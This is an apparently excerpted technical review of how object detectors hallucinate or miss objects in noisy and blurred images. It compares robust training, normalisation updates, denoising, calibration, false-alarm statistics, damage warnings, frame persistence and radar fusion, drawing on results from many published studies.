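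The gains differ widely between corruptions, although the training copies included all 15. On COCO, at an overlap of 0.5, YOLOv4 gained 24.6 points on impulse noise and about 16 on Gaussian and shot noise, but only 4 to 5 on defocus, motion and zoom blur. This may be because the program draws each pixel separately, so neighbouring pixels no longer form a common streak and even copies based on blur look grainy.

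Ofori-Oduro and Amer also tested four corruptions that they had not used in training (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation). The gain on Pascal VOC was 5.6 points, compared with 9.5 on the 15 corruptions used in training. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the training set, so the gain could be smaller for a disturbance that does not, such as the coloured strips from radio interference. Stylised training gained 4.8 points on the same four corruptions without using any of the 19.

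Stylised training also helped in more realistic conditions, though sometimes only slightly. In dense simulated fog, the AP of Faster R-CNN on street scenes rose from 18.7 to 26.2. For a detector trained on daytime photographs, AP at night rose from 21.5 to 22.5.

### Updating the normalisation

The mean and spread that batch normalisation uses come from training and may not fit noisy images. A simple correction is to mix in values measured on the incoming images:

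$$\mu' = (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

In the earlier example, noise raised a feature's normalised average from 0 to 1. The average drops to 0.5 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and returns to 0 with $\alpha = 1$. The method needs no labels or retraining.

The correction subtracts the same amount at every position, so it could lower scores that noise has raised across the whole background, but it can't remove a chance pattern that resembles a person in one spot. The measured mean also depends on the scene. It changes when a car enters a tunnel, for example, even if the image is sharp.

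*Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) reports that adjusting the batch normalization statistics raised a driving detector's average score under motion blur from 0.3330 to 0.3555. But one method of adjusting them made the detector worse when the test images resembled the training images. The estimates of the statistics were also poor when the detector processed only a few images at a time, which is a drawback in a car that has to react to each frame.

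Some methods go further and adjust the network's weights during use. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (2026), which studies vehicles that share what their cameras detect, found this unstable for the detectors it tested. The paper also found that, for every type of camera corruption, feature statistics moved steadily further from their training values as the corruption became more severe. This supports the idea that there is a shift to correct, but doesn't show that correcting it removes false boxes. In the question-answering models discussed earlier, a similar correction recovered almost nothing under noise.

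Research on adapting detectors during use also relies mostly on AP. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025), for example, uses AP on the corrupted versions of Pascal VOC and COCO. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) does report that adaptation typically removed clear false positives and duplicates and recovered missed objects, but the evidence is a set of example images of street scenes, dark scenes, comics and clip art.

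### Filtering before downsampling

Smoothing the features before each step that shrinks the grid should prevent aliasing, which turns fine stripes into coarse bands. A common choice is to replace each value with a quarter of its left neighbour, half of itself and a quarter of its right neighbour, and then do the same vertically. This multiplies the strength of stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels by

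$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{p}\right)$$

Stripes that repeat every 2.2 pixels keep 2% of their strength, so the false bands nearly disappear, while stripes that repeat every 8 pixels keep 85%. The standard deviation of independent noise drops to 37.5% of its original value. The image also loses some real fine detail, which matters most for small, distant objects.

The case for this remedy is theoretical. A literature search found no test of it on a detector with noisy or blurred images, so its effect on false boxes and misses is unknown. It probably helps less with blur than with noise, because a blurred image has little fine detail to turn into coarse patterns.

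### Training a small add-on

Retraining a whole detector takes a lot of computation and can make it lose abilities it learned earlier. *Robust Onion* instead freezes the detector GLIP and trains two small additions to its backbone. The first gives every layer a 32-by-32 grid of trainable values, which is stretched to the layer's size and added to its features. The second is a single attention step that lets features from all layers exchange information. Together they have 2.41 million trainable parameters, about 1/96 of the full detector's 231.76 million.

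The researchers trained the additions on BDD100K, a set of real driving images that includes rain, snow and fog. They then tested the detector on other datasets without further training.

| Test images | Original GLIP | With trained additions | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, all conditions | 31.4 | 55.2 | 66.4 |
| DAWN, bad weather | 33.8 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 21.4 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
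| Virtual KITTI 2, simulated driving | 20.9 | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| COCO | 46.6 | 33.4 | 3.0 |

The figures are AP at an overlap of 0.5 for BDD100K and mAP for the rest. The small additions did about as well as full retraining on the three other driving datasets but fell 11 points short on BDD100K itself. They preserved far more of the detector's ability on ordinary photographs, though it still lost 13 points on COCO.

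Much of the improvement may have little to do with image quality. AP on BDD100K rose by 24.4 points in rain and by 23.4 points under partly cloudy skies, so the detector evidently learned a lot about street scenes and their labels in general. On the bad-weather photographs in DAWN, the gain was only 2.3 points overall. The experiment didn't add sensor noise or motion blur, and the scores don't separate invented objects from missed ones.

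### Did denoising beat doing nothing?

*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection*, the July 2026 preprint about people and mannequins, tested five denoisers in the last of its three stages. The researchers denoised the images at each noise level, retrained YOLOv8m through YOLOv12m on them, and again measured mAP at an overlap of 0.5.

| Denoiser | How it works | Average change in mAP |
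|---|---|---|
| BM3D | Groups similar blocks of the image and filters them together | −0.0049 |
| Gaussian filter | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | −0.0086 |
| DnCNN | A neural network estimates the noise and subtracts it | −0.0127 |
| Tuned autoencoder | An autoencoder whose settings a search program chose | −0.0322 |
| Autoencoder | A neural network shrinks the image internally and rebuilds it | −0.0351 |

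These changes are measured against the score on noisy images without denoising, as the preprint's full results for the Gaussian filter confirm. Averaged over the five detectors and five noise levels, mAP was 0.8723 without denoising and 0.8637 with the filter, a difference of −0.0086. All five denoisers therefore did worse on average than leaving the noise in. According to the abstract, BM3D and DnCNN restored performance most effectively, but BM3D lowered average mAP too, though by less than the other denoisers.

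It's less clear whether the baseline detectors were also retrained. The preprint describes them in one place as the clean-trained detectors without any adjustment, but elsewhere lists "no denoising" among six methods that were each followed by retraining. The scores suggest they were retrained. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the 0–255 scale barely changes an image, yet at that level one of YOLOv11m's scores, which the preprint calls accuracy, rose from 0.759 to 0.800, then fell to 0.713 at a noise level of 5. Scores from separately trained detectors could vary that much, but a single detector with fixed weights would be unlikely to.

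If the baseline detectors were retrained on noisy images, that training worked better than denoising, and we can't use the small losses in this study to judge how a detector trained on clean images would perform on noisy ones. If they were not retrained, denoising the images and retraining the detectors gave worse results than leaving both unchanged.

Precision and recall also give a rough estimate of both kinds of error for the Gaussian filter, as they did for the sea urchins. On average, there were about 9.7 false positives for every 100 labelled objects with or without the filter, while missed objects rose from 16.8 to 17.4 with it. The filter raised mAP by 0.003 at the lowest noise level but lowered it by 0.019 at the highest. The researchers used a wider filter for stronger noise, so it also blurred the images more.

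The preprint reports only mAP for the other denoisers, but it mentions that the autoencoder sometimes left a detector with no detections. At least part of the drop in mAP with the autoencoder therefore came from missed objects.

BM3D's small average loss may not be meaningful. Over 40% of it comes from one of the 25 results, in which YOLOv11m scored 0.793 instead of 0.846 at a noise level of 5. The rest could be chance, because the test set has only about 200 images. The noise itself had lowered mAP by only about 0.015 on average, so denoising had little to recover.

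### Studies in which restoration helped

Restoration has worked better where the damage was greater. In *CoRE-UIR* (2026), a restoration network for aerial images recovered about three quarters of the mAP that a clean-trained YOLO11s had lost on synthetically degraded images. In the published examples, with motion blur and low light, the detector found more of the vehicles and pedestrians after restoration, so at least some of the gain came from fewer missed objects.

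*Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) made a comparison similar to the one in the July 2026 preprint and got the opposite result. It trained separate YOLO11n detectors on good, degraded and restored satellite images. Restoration brought mAP at an overlap of 0.5 to 72.4% and precision to 85.0%, close to the values for good images and well above those for degraded ones. The gain in precision doesn't show whether the number of false boxes fell.

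The effect also depends on the restorer. Ofori-Oduro and Amer put three image enhancers in front of YOLOv4 on Pascal VOC. URIE, which was trained on the 15 test corruptions, raised average mAP on them by 5.6 points but lowered it by 9.2 on four corruptions it had not been trained on. DeepN, a denoiser, raised mAP on noisy images by about 5 points but lowered it so much on other corruptions that the average fell by 11. OWAN, which had not been trained on the 15 corruptions, lowered the average by 12.4.

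The benefit of denoising also depends on the detector. *Can Optical Denoising Clean Sonar Images?* (2025) tested nine denoisers with four detectors. On one sonar dataset, the best denoiser improved SSD's mAP by only 0.006, while on another, eight of the nine improved it significantly. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) trained restoration and detection together and reported mAP gains of 2.0 to 2.9 points over other methods for YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 in real haze and darkness.

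A few studies do discuss the types of error:

- For YOLO11 on drone images with synthetic fog, *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) treats missed objects as the main problem, and dehazing recovered part of the lost performance.
- *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) reports fewer false alarms as well as fewer misses when Faster R-CNN trained on dehazed images rather than clear ones. This shows the value of matching the training images to the restored ones, but it isn't a comparison with leaving the haze in.
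- In *AstroSURE* (2026), three denoisers visibly reduced false detections in a simulated image of the night sky and also increased the share of real objects found.

The astronomy result is the most direct evidence that denoising can remove detections caused by noise. However, the detector was SExtractor, which picks out groups of pixels brighter than the sky around them. Random bright pixels can trigger it directly, and the false detections were only a few pixels in size. A neural detector needs something more like an object to trigger it, so removing grain may help it much less. A fourth denoiser also left SExtractor with no correct detections.

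### How restoration can add objects

Blur and noise destroy information, so the same damaged image could have come from many different scenes. Suppose blur has averaged two neighbouring pixels to 50. The originals could both have been 50, as on plain road, or 0 and 100, as at a sharp edge. Restoration software has to produce one version, and a neural network produces the one that best fits its training images. If dark patches at the roadside were usually pedestrians in those images, the network might sharpen a smudge into a pedestrian.

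A plain Gaussian filter can't strengthen an edge, for the same reason blur can't. But it can turn fine grain into larger blotches, which could matter because both people and the face detector RetinaFace reported more faces in noise with a medium level of detail. Nobody seems to have tested whether denoised grain causes more false detections in ordinary scenes.

Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, distinguish two kinds of invented detail. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the process that damaged the image, $x$ for the true image and $\hat{x}$ for the restored one, the first kind contradicts the damaged image:

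$$\mathcal{A}(\hat{x}) \neq \mathcal{A}(x)$$

Software can often detect the first kind of error by blurring the restored image again and comparing the result with the input. The second kind is wrong but fits the input, so $\mathcal{A}(\hat{x}) = \mathcal{A}(x)$ although $\hat{x} \neq x$. In the two-pixel example, a false edge of 0 and 100 still averages to 50. Finding such an error requires the true image or knowledge of the scene.

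Kim and colleagues deliberately produced both kinds of invented detail in brain scans, the kind that contradicts the input and the kind that fits it, to test whether the usual measures of image quality detect them. AUC shows how well each measure separates scans with invented detail from scans without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PSNR scored 0.59 for detail that contradicted the input and 0.51 for detail that fitted it. LPIPS, which compares images by neural-network features, scored 0.51 and 0.50. On 300 real outputs from three restoration networks, PSNR scored 0.58 and LPIPS 0.42, while the best version of the researchers' own measure scored 0.79.

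A restorer with excellent PSNR can still invent structures. The study didn't run an object detector, so it doesn't show how often invented detail leads to a false box. The study's generator produced only weak changes in smooth areas, which might mean that plain road is less at risk than cluttered background.

Restoration can also do harm when there is nothing to restore. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, used a small detector to find promising regions, removed haze from those regions and passed the result to a larger detector. This helped in fog but made detection worse on clear images. That is a result about overall performance, so it isn't evidence of invented objects. A simple model of haze suggests one way a dehazer can damage a clear image:

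$$I = tJ + (1-t)A$$

$I$ is the hazy image, $J$ the clear scene, $A$ the colour of the haze and $t$ the share of light that gets through. To recover $J$, software subtracts the haze and divides by $t$. If it wrongly estimates $t = 0.5$ for a clear image, it doubles the contrast, including that of sensor noise and faint shadows. Kumar and Chadha's system may have failed for a different reason.

*TaskGuard* (2026) has the clearest examples involving a detector. In one image, the detector missed every labelled object before restoration and found them all afterwards. In another, restoration led it to report a car in the lower right corner where there was none. In a third, it correctly labelled a cow in the degraded image but called it a horse after restoration, with higher confidence. The car appears to be a hallucinated detection, while the horse is a wrong label. These are selected examples,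 so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

Researchers could measure the rate by adding restored copies of the images to the paired test and counting how many false boxes restoration adds and how many it removes. They should restore the clean images too, since cameras mostly produce clean images in normal use.

*TaskGuard* proposes deciding for each image whether to accept the restored version. The detector's confidence alone would be a poor basis for that decision, because in the cow example the wrong label, "horse", had the higher confidence.

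## Can a system tell which detections to distrust?

A system can often tell that an image is noisy or blurred, but identifying which boxes are false is much harder. Confidence scores are only a rough guide, because some false boxes score higher than some correct ones. Other checks compare each detection with a statistical model of the background, or test whether a box reappears in later frames. The tests on corrupted images described below measured overall accuracy, calibration or the ability to flag whole images, so they don't show how many hallucinated detections these checks remove.

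### Raising the threshold

The simplest precaution is to raise the confidence threshold, but this removes correct boxes along with false ones. Wu and colleagues tested a similar filter on Faster R-CNN. The usual software ignores this detector's background score when it selects boxes to report. They discarded every box whose background score was higher than all of its class scores. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these errors per 100 labelled objects, on photographs without added noise or blur:

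| Test set | False positives | Missed objects | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 58 → 28 | 30 → 35 | 40.2 → 39.1 |
| BDD100K, driving | 45 → 20 | 28 → 36 | 26.4 → 25.2 |

The filter cut false positives by more than half, but the detector missed 5 to 8 more objects per 100. Judged by mAP alone, the filter would seem slightly harmful. Wu and colleagues note that most of the discarded boxes were false positives with low overlap, so many of them may have been badly placed boxes on real objects.

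The best confidence threshold differs between detectors. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) found that the LRP error on COCO was lowest at a threshold of about 0.30 for the one-stage detector ATSS and about 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At those thresholds, both detectors reported about six boxes per image, compared with an average of 7.3 labelled objects, while ATSS without a threshold reported 86 boxes per image.

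A threshold that works on clean images may not work on noisy ones. In the firearm study, the share of reported boxes that were wrong rose with the noise, although the threshold stayed the same. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because it reduces false candidates only by missing more objects, and the reverse. For the made-up detector A in the earlier calculation, a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.27 false candidates per noisy image and misses 16% of the objects. A threshold of 0.32 would lower the misses to 7%, the level on clean images, but give about two false candidates per image. A threshold of 0.73 would reduce false candidates to 0.013 per image but miss 37% of the objects.

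### Is a score of 0.8 right 80% of the time?

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its detections are correct. Of 1,000 detections that score about 0.8, around 800 should be correct. Calibration doesn't identify which 200 are wrong, but it makes the scores more useful for deciding whether a self-driving car should brake at once or wait for another frame.

For a detector, it also matters how well a correct box fits. Oksuz and colleagues therefore multiply the share of correct boxes by their average overlap with the objects, and compare the product with the confidence score. They sort the boxes of each class into 25 bins by score and average the differences:

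$$\text{LaECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{25} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\Big|\,\bar p_j - \text{precision}_j \times \overline{\text{IoU}}_j\,\Big|$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of boxes in bin $j$, $n$ is the total number of boxes, and $\bar p_j$ is the average score in the bin. The final calibration error is the average over all classes.

Suppose the boxes in one bin have an average score of 0.8. The difference is zero if every box is correct and the average overlap is 0.8. It is also zero if 80% of the boxes are correct and fit perfectly, while the other 20% mark nothing. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a detector rarely reports objects that aren't there.

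Oksuz and colleagues trained detectors on COCO and tested them on 45,000 photographs from another dataset. They did the same with two driving datasets. They then damaged each test image with one of the 15 standard corruptions, chosen at random, at severities 1, 3 and 5. Every row of the table except the first uses confidence scores adjusted by a linear correction fitted on clean images.

| Detector | Calibration error, uncorrupted → corrupted | LRP error, uncorrupted → corrupted |
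|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, no correction | 41.7 → 43.9 | 74.8 → 84.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 17.3 → 18.1 | 74.9 → 84.4 |
| ATSS | 16.6 → 18.2 | 74.0 → 83.2 |
| Deformable-DETR | 16.4 → 17.9 | 72.3 → 81.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 9.5 → 7.2 | 73.1 → 83.0 |
| ATSS, driving | 8.8 → 6.8 | 71.5 → 81.5 |

Corruption raised the LRP error by about ten points in every row but hardly changed the calibration error, which fell for the driving detectors. One reason may be that the calibration error covers only the boxes a detector reports. If noise hides half of the objects and the detector reports nothing in their place, the calibration error can stay the same.

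The results may also look better than they would in practice. The detectors could reject images at severity 5 without a penalty, so the results for corrupted images may leave out some of the worst ones. The uncorrupted photographs already differed from the training images, so the baseline doesn't show the detectors at their best. The test also averaged noise and blur together with snow, fog and compression, so the scores could have become too high under noise without changing the average much.

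Other work has improved calibration mainly on ordinary images. *Beyond Classification* (2023) penalized calibration error during training, which consistently reduced it for several detectors on COCO, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) notes that most calibration research focuses on images similar to the training data.

### Limiting the expected number of false alarms

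A contrario methods set the detection threshold by calculating how many false alarms would occur by chance. They start with a deliberately simple model of an image that contains only background, and report a pattern only if that model would almost never produce it.

For an image of bright and dark pixels, the simple model scatters the bright pixels at random. If a region of $\nu$ pixels contains $\kappa$ bright ones, the expected number of regions that would look at least as striking by chance is

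$$\text{NFA} = \eta \sum_{i=\kappa}^{\nu} \binom{\nu}{i} p^i (1-p)^{\nu-i}$$

where $\eta$ is the number of regions tested and $p$ is the share of bright pixels in the whole image.

Suppose 5% of the pixels are bright and the program tests 10,000 regions of 20 pixels. By chance, about 3.3 regions will contain at least six bright pixels, 0.34 will contain at least seven, and 0.03 at least eight. To keep the expected number of false alarms below 0.1, the program must require at least eight.

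With 40,000 regions, the program would require nine bright pixels. *Robust infrared small target detection using self-supervised and a contrario paradigms* (2024) explains that a larger image therefore doesn't lead to more false alarms in total. The requirement also rises with noise. If noise doubles the share of bright pixels to 10%, the requirement for 10,000 regions goes from eight to ten. But the formula treats the pixels as independent. Blur and smoothing make bright pixels cluster, so the program would then underestimate the number of false alarms.

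*A Contrario Paradigm for YOLO-based Infrared Small Target Detection* (Ciocarlan, Le Hegarat-Mascle and colleagues, 2024) builds this rule into YOLOv7-tiny to detect small warm targets, some only two or three pixels across, in infrared images. The original formula doesn't work in training because it needs pixels that are either bright or dark, and its result changes in jumps. The researchers replaced the bright-pixel count with a sum of values between 0 and 1, taken from the network's features, and used a smooth approximation of the formula. The resulting score replaces YOLO's objectness score.

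On a dataset of 427 infrared images, precision rose from 96.9% to 98.6%, while recall fell from 96.2% to 95.9%. False positives fell from about 3.1 to 1.4 per 100 targets. The test set had only about 85 images, so this drop amounts to one or two boxes, although the figures are averages over three training runs. The benefit was much larger when training data was scarce, with AP rising from 51.3 to 90.5 for 15 training images.

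### A test based on the image's own background

Ciocarlan, Le Hégarat-Mascle and Lefebvre (2025), in *Anomaly-Aware YOLO*, use a related test that applies to features instead of bright pixels. It aims to limit the probability of at least one false alarm in an image, which is almost the same as the expected number when both are small. For each candidate, the network computes eight feature values, none of them negative. The test assumes that background values follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. If $m$ is the average value over the feature map, the probability that the eight values for a background candidate add up to at least $s$ is

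$$P(S \ge s) = e^{-s/m}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\frac{(s/m)^k}{k!}$$

With $m = 1$, the eight values add up to 8 on average. The probability of a sum of at least 24 is about 0.00005, so about 0.4 of 8,400 candidates would be expected to reach it by chance. For a sum of at least 32, the expected number is 0.0009.

Because the program calculates $m$ from each image, the test can adapt to noise. If noise doubles all the feature values, $m$ doubles too, and a background sum of 24 has a probability of 9%, so it no longer stands out. This should help against grain that covers the whole image, but not against a local disturbance such as a coloured strip. Ciocarlan and colleagues acknowledge that real feature values aren't independent, so the probabilities are not guarantees.

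They added the test to five detectors and compared each with its original version on two datasets of infrared images.

| Detector | False alarms per image, easier set | False alarms per image, harder set | Targets found, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.24 → 0.07 | 86.1% → 90.1% |
| YOLOv7 | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 92.3% → 89.4% |
| YOLOv9-tiny | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 88.1% → 89.4% |
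| YOLOv7-tiny with another add-on | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 83.4% → 91.1% |
| YOLOv5-seg | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 85.1% → 91.1% |

A box counts as correct here if it overlaps a target by at least 5%, so badly placed boxes rarely count as false alarms. This makes the figures a closer measure of hallucinated detections than most.

YOLOv7-tiny improved the most with the test, dropping from about 48 false alarms to 14 on the 200 test images of the harder set. But false alarms rose slightly for three of the five detectors on that set, although all three also found more targets.

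Ciocarlan and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images. The modified detectors were more robust, but they measured this with F1, a score that combines precision and recall, so the improvement could come from fewer misses rather than fewer false alarms. In a separate test on four phone photographs of the sky, a rival detector reported a target in empty sky, while the modified YOLOv7-tiny gave no false alarms.

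The method is less suitable for street scenes because it detects small, rare departures from the background and tends to miss large or numerous objects. A car filling a quarter of the image would also raise the average that the test uses as its measure of the background.

### Teaching a detector to reject look-alikes

Wu and colleagues studied a different cause of false detections, objects that the detector never learned. They first audited the 1,852 images of the older test set mentioned earlier, which should have contained only such objects. A detector that recognises over 500 categories found 220 objects from classes the tested detectors had learned, in 104 of the images. The test had counted correct detections of these objects, such as a box on a car, as hallucinations. Wu and colleagues estimated that these objects made up 12.75% of all detected objects in the test for detectors trained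 on Pascal VOC and 13.77% in the test for those trained on BDD100K. These are only estimates because a detector, not a person, identified the objects.

The mislabelled images made filters for unfamiliar objects look worse than they were. Researchers usually adjust such a filter to keep 95% of the detections on ordinary images, then measure the share of detections of unfamiliar objects that get through. The mislabelling raised that share by 9.85 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K.

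To reduce false detections, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on their original training images plus about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes without belonging to them. They treated everything in the added images as background. They also tested a filter that compares each detection's features with those of its nearest neighbours among known examples and discards the detection if the features differ too much.

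The table gives the number of boxes on their two new test sets combined, 2,000 images in all. An ideal detector would return none.

| Detector and training data | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both | Reduction with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| YOLOv10, Pascal VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
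| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
| RT-DETR, Pascal VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

The 91% figure in the paper's abstract requires both fine-tuning and filtering. Fine-tuning alone removed between 48% and 85% of the boxes. For YOLOv10 on BDD100K, it lowered mAP by about one point. A filter adjusted in the usual way would also discard about one in 20 detections on ordinary images.

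Many of the removed boxes contained real objects with the wrong label. In one experiment, a detector reported over 1,000 pedestrians in images of horses. After fine-tuning on 100 of those images, it reported roughly 300 pedestrians in the remaining 900 or so.

The study didn't test noise or blur, and Wu and colleagues treat disturbed pixels as a separate problem that needs a different kind of training. Their method might still prevent some false boxes in noisy images. Noise adds edges and texture, and heat maps suggested that the original YOLOv10's false detections of birds depended on edges, corners and background texture, especially foliage. The fine-tuned version relied less on the background.

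But fine-tuning also lowered the detector's average confidence on look-alike images from 0.46 to 0.29. If its confidence fell by a similar amount for people who appear faint in noisy images, it would miss more of them. Researchers could test this by running the original and fine-tuned detectors on noisy images of roads with and without people.

### Recognising a damaged image

A system can also estimate uncertainty for the whole image before relying on any of the boxes. Oksuz and colleagues average one minus the score over the three most confident boxes, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2. In their tests, uncertainty increased with the severity of the corruption. But the measure can be badly wrong about hallucinations, because on an empty road it would be low if the detector reported three confident false boxes and high if it reported no confident boxes.

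*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* avoids this problem by measuring image damage without using the boxes. The researchers attach a small network to several layers of a detector's backbone. For each image, this network produces a vector (a list of numbers) scaled to a length of 1.

In training, the researchers take two photographs of different scenes, such as a kitchen and a street, and damage both in the same way, for example with blur followed by noise. The network is trained to make the vectors of these two images more similar and the vectors of images with different damage less similar. Because the scenes differ, the network has to rely on the type of damage. The researchers also shrink some damaged images and enlarge them again, so that the network learns to tell apart images with nearly the same damage.

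They then average the vectors of clean photographs to get a prototype $\mu$. The warning score for an image with vector $z$ is

$$S = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

The score is 0 if the vector points in the same direction as the prototype and 1 if the two are at right angles. A user can set the warning threshold on clean images, for example so that 5% of them trigger a warning.

The table gives AUC values for how well this score and several alternatives separated corrupted COCO images from clean ones. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

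| Warning signal | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the clean prototype, YOLOv10 | 88.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |
| Same distance, with features from the image-quality model ARNIQA | 73.6% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| Histograms of feature values, YOLOv10 | 64.4% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Distance to the nearest training features, YOLOv10 | 65.9% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Low confidence of the top three boxes, RetinaNet | 52.9% | 61.5% | 77.7% |

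The results were similar with YOLOv9, YOLO11 or RT-DETR in place of YOLOv10. Part of the method's advantage probably comes from training on artificial damage that was similar, but not identical, to the test corruptions. The competing methods based on YOLOv10 features or box confidence were trained only on ordinary COCO images. On real snow, rain and fog, the method's AUC ranged from about 64% to 97%, and adding artificial weather to the training images improved it.

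Even a good warning score can produce mostly false warnings if damaged frames are rare. If 1% of frames are damaged, and the system flags 90% of those and 5% of the clean ones, about 85% of its warnings will be false.

The score also applies to the whole image. If the detector reports five real cars and one hallucinated person in a noisy frame, the score doesn't identify which of the six boxes is false. The system could raise the confidence threshold for flagged frames, but noise mostly causes missed objects, and a higher threshold would cause more of them. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* instead suggests taking another image, processing the current one or switching to another model, which could be one trained on corrupted images.

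### Waiting for more frames

Video provides another check, because a hallucinated detection caused by random noise may disappear in the next frame. Suppose a false box appears at one spot with a probability of 0.05 per frame, independently each time. The probability that it appears in three given frames in a row is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

At ten frames a second, this would cut alarms at that spot from about 43,000 a day to about 100. Requiring five frames in a row would cut them to roughly one every four days.

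The system also takes longer to react to real objects. If the detector finds a real person with probability $q$ in each frame, independently, the average wait for three detections in a row is

$$\frac{1+q+q^2}{q^3}$$

frames. With $q = 0.9$, this is 3.7 frames. If noise reduces $q$ to 0.5, it is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 5 metres in the first case and 19 metres in the second.

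A less strict rule could require detections in at least three of any five consecutive frames. With $q = 0.5$, a given set of five frames passes this test 50% of the time, whereas three given consecutive frames all contain a detection only 12.5% of the time. For the false box, the probability rises from 0.000125 to about 0.0012.

In practice, errors in successive frames are often related. Suppose that a false box, once it has appeared, has an 80% chance of appearing again in the next frame. The probability of three in a row is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032, or 256 times the value for independent frames. Several things could cause this:

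- A shadow or kerb that looks like a person stays in the scene, so the detector may report it in every frame.
- Faulty pixels and other fixed sensor patterns disturb the same part of every image.
- Vibration repeats. If a camera shakes 30 times a second and records 30 frames a second, it can capture the same blur each time.

When a camera is on a moving car, a fixed pattern of sensor noise stays at the same place in the image while the road moves past. A tracking program could therefore flag a box as suspect if it doesn't move with the scene, but it would need an exception for a car ahead travelling at the same speed.

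A deliberate disturbance can also make a false detection last across frames. In the most successful *Poltergeist* video, tuned blur created the chosen object in about three quarters of the frames. The remaining frames were too few to prevent a run of at least three consecutive false detections somewhere in the video, so a three-frame rule would not have stopped the attack. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* checks each frame separately and notes that using consistency across video frames needs its own evaluation.

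### Comparing with a second sensor

A second sensor can help when it doesn't share the camera's errors. Radar measures reflected radio waves, so noise in the camera image doesn't affect it. Suppose a camera reports a nonexistent person once in 100,000 frames, and the radar picks up a stray reflection at the same place in 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, they will coincide once in ten million frames. At 864,000 frames a day, requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms from eight or nine a day to about one every 12 days.

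Two cameras offer less protection. Their sensor noise is independent, but a shadow that looks like a person can cause a false detection in both, and vibration can blur both images at once if the cameras share a mount.

The benefit also depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. Suppose the camera detects 90% of people, the radar detects 80%, and their misses are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors report a person, it responds to 72% of people, or 36% if noise halves the camera's detection rate. If it brakes when either sensor reports a person, it responds to 98%, or 89% with the noisy camera. But it also brakes for every person the camera hallucinates.
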